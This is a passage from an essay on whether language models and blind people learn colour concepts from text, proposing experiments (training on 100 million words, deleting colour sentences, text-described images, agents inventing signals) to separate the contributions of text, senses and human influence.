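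Agreement between a language model and an image model trained without captions is better evidence, because the image model was not trained on human words. But its data also reflects human interests and biology, since people chose what to photograph and built cameras to record red, green and blue to suit human eyes.

### Comparisons that would separate the factors

Researchers could test how much the amount of text matters by training models on about 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear by early adolescence. If such a model learned the colour wheel but not the colours of axolotls, its knowledge of colour would resemble a blind person's more than GPT-4's does. If it learned neither, blind people must be getting more out of each sentence, perhaps because of their other senses or their human brains.

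Researchers could test where in text knowledge of colours comes from by removing every sentence that contains a colour word, training a model on the rest, and then teaching it the colour words from a few examples. If it quickly worked out which other colours were alike, ordinary talk about fire, ice and fruit would already contain much of the structure of colour similarity. Van Paridon and Lupyan's deletions suggest that such talk contains some of it. A model that needed thousands of sentences about colour would depend more on what people say directly about colours.

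Chalmers suggests separating the senses from the information they provide by describing all of an image-trained model's pictures in text and giving the descriptions to a text-only model. He expects the two models, if sufficiently powerful and similar in design, to do about equally well on questions asked in words. If they did, the text-only model would have needed the information in the pictures but not the ability to see them. The descriptions would have to be far more detailed than ordinary captions.

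The closest artificial counterpart to a person born blind would be a model trained on text, sound and touch but not images. Researchers could ask this model, and a text-only model trained on the same text, the questions about real and invented objects that Kim, Aheimer and colleagues asked blind people. If the model with sound and touch reasoned better about colour, that would show that senses can help with concepts they don't directly detect. Blind people's success would then be a poor guide to what text-only models can do.

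None of these experiments would show whether a learner could find human concepts without human help. To test this, researchers could place artificial agents in a simulated world without any human text, labels or feedback, give different groups different sensors and limbs, and let each group invent its own signals while solving practical problems. If groups that sense infrared or grip with suction cups developed signals for much the same kinds of object and action, this would support the natural abstraction hypothesis far better than agreement between blind and sighted people does. The designers would still have to choose the world and the problems, and could easily build their own concepts into both.
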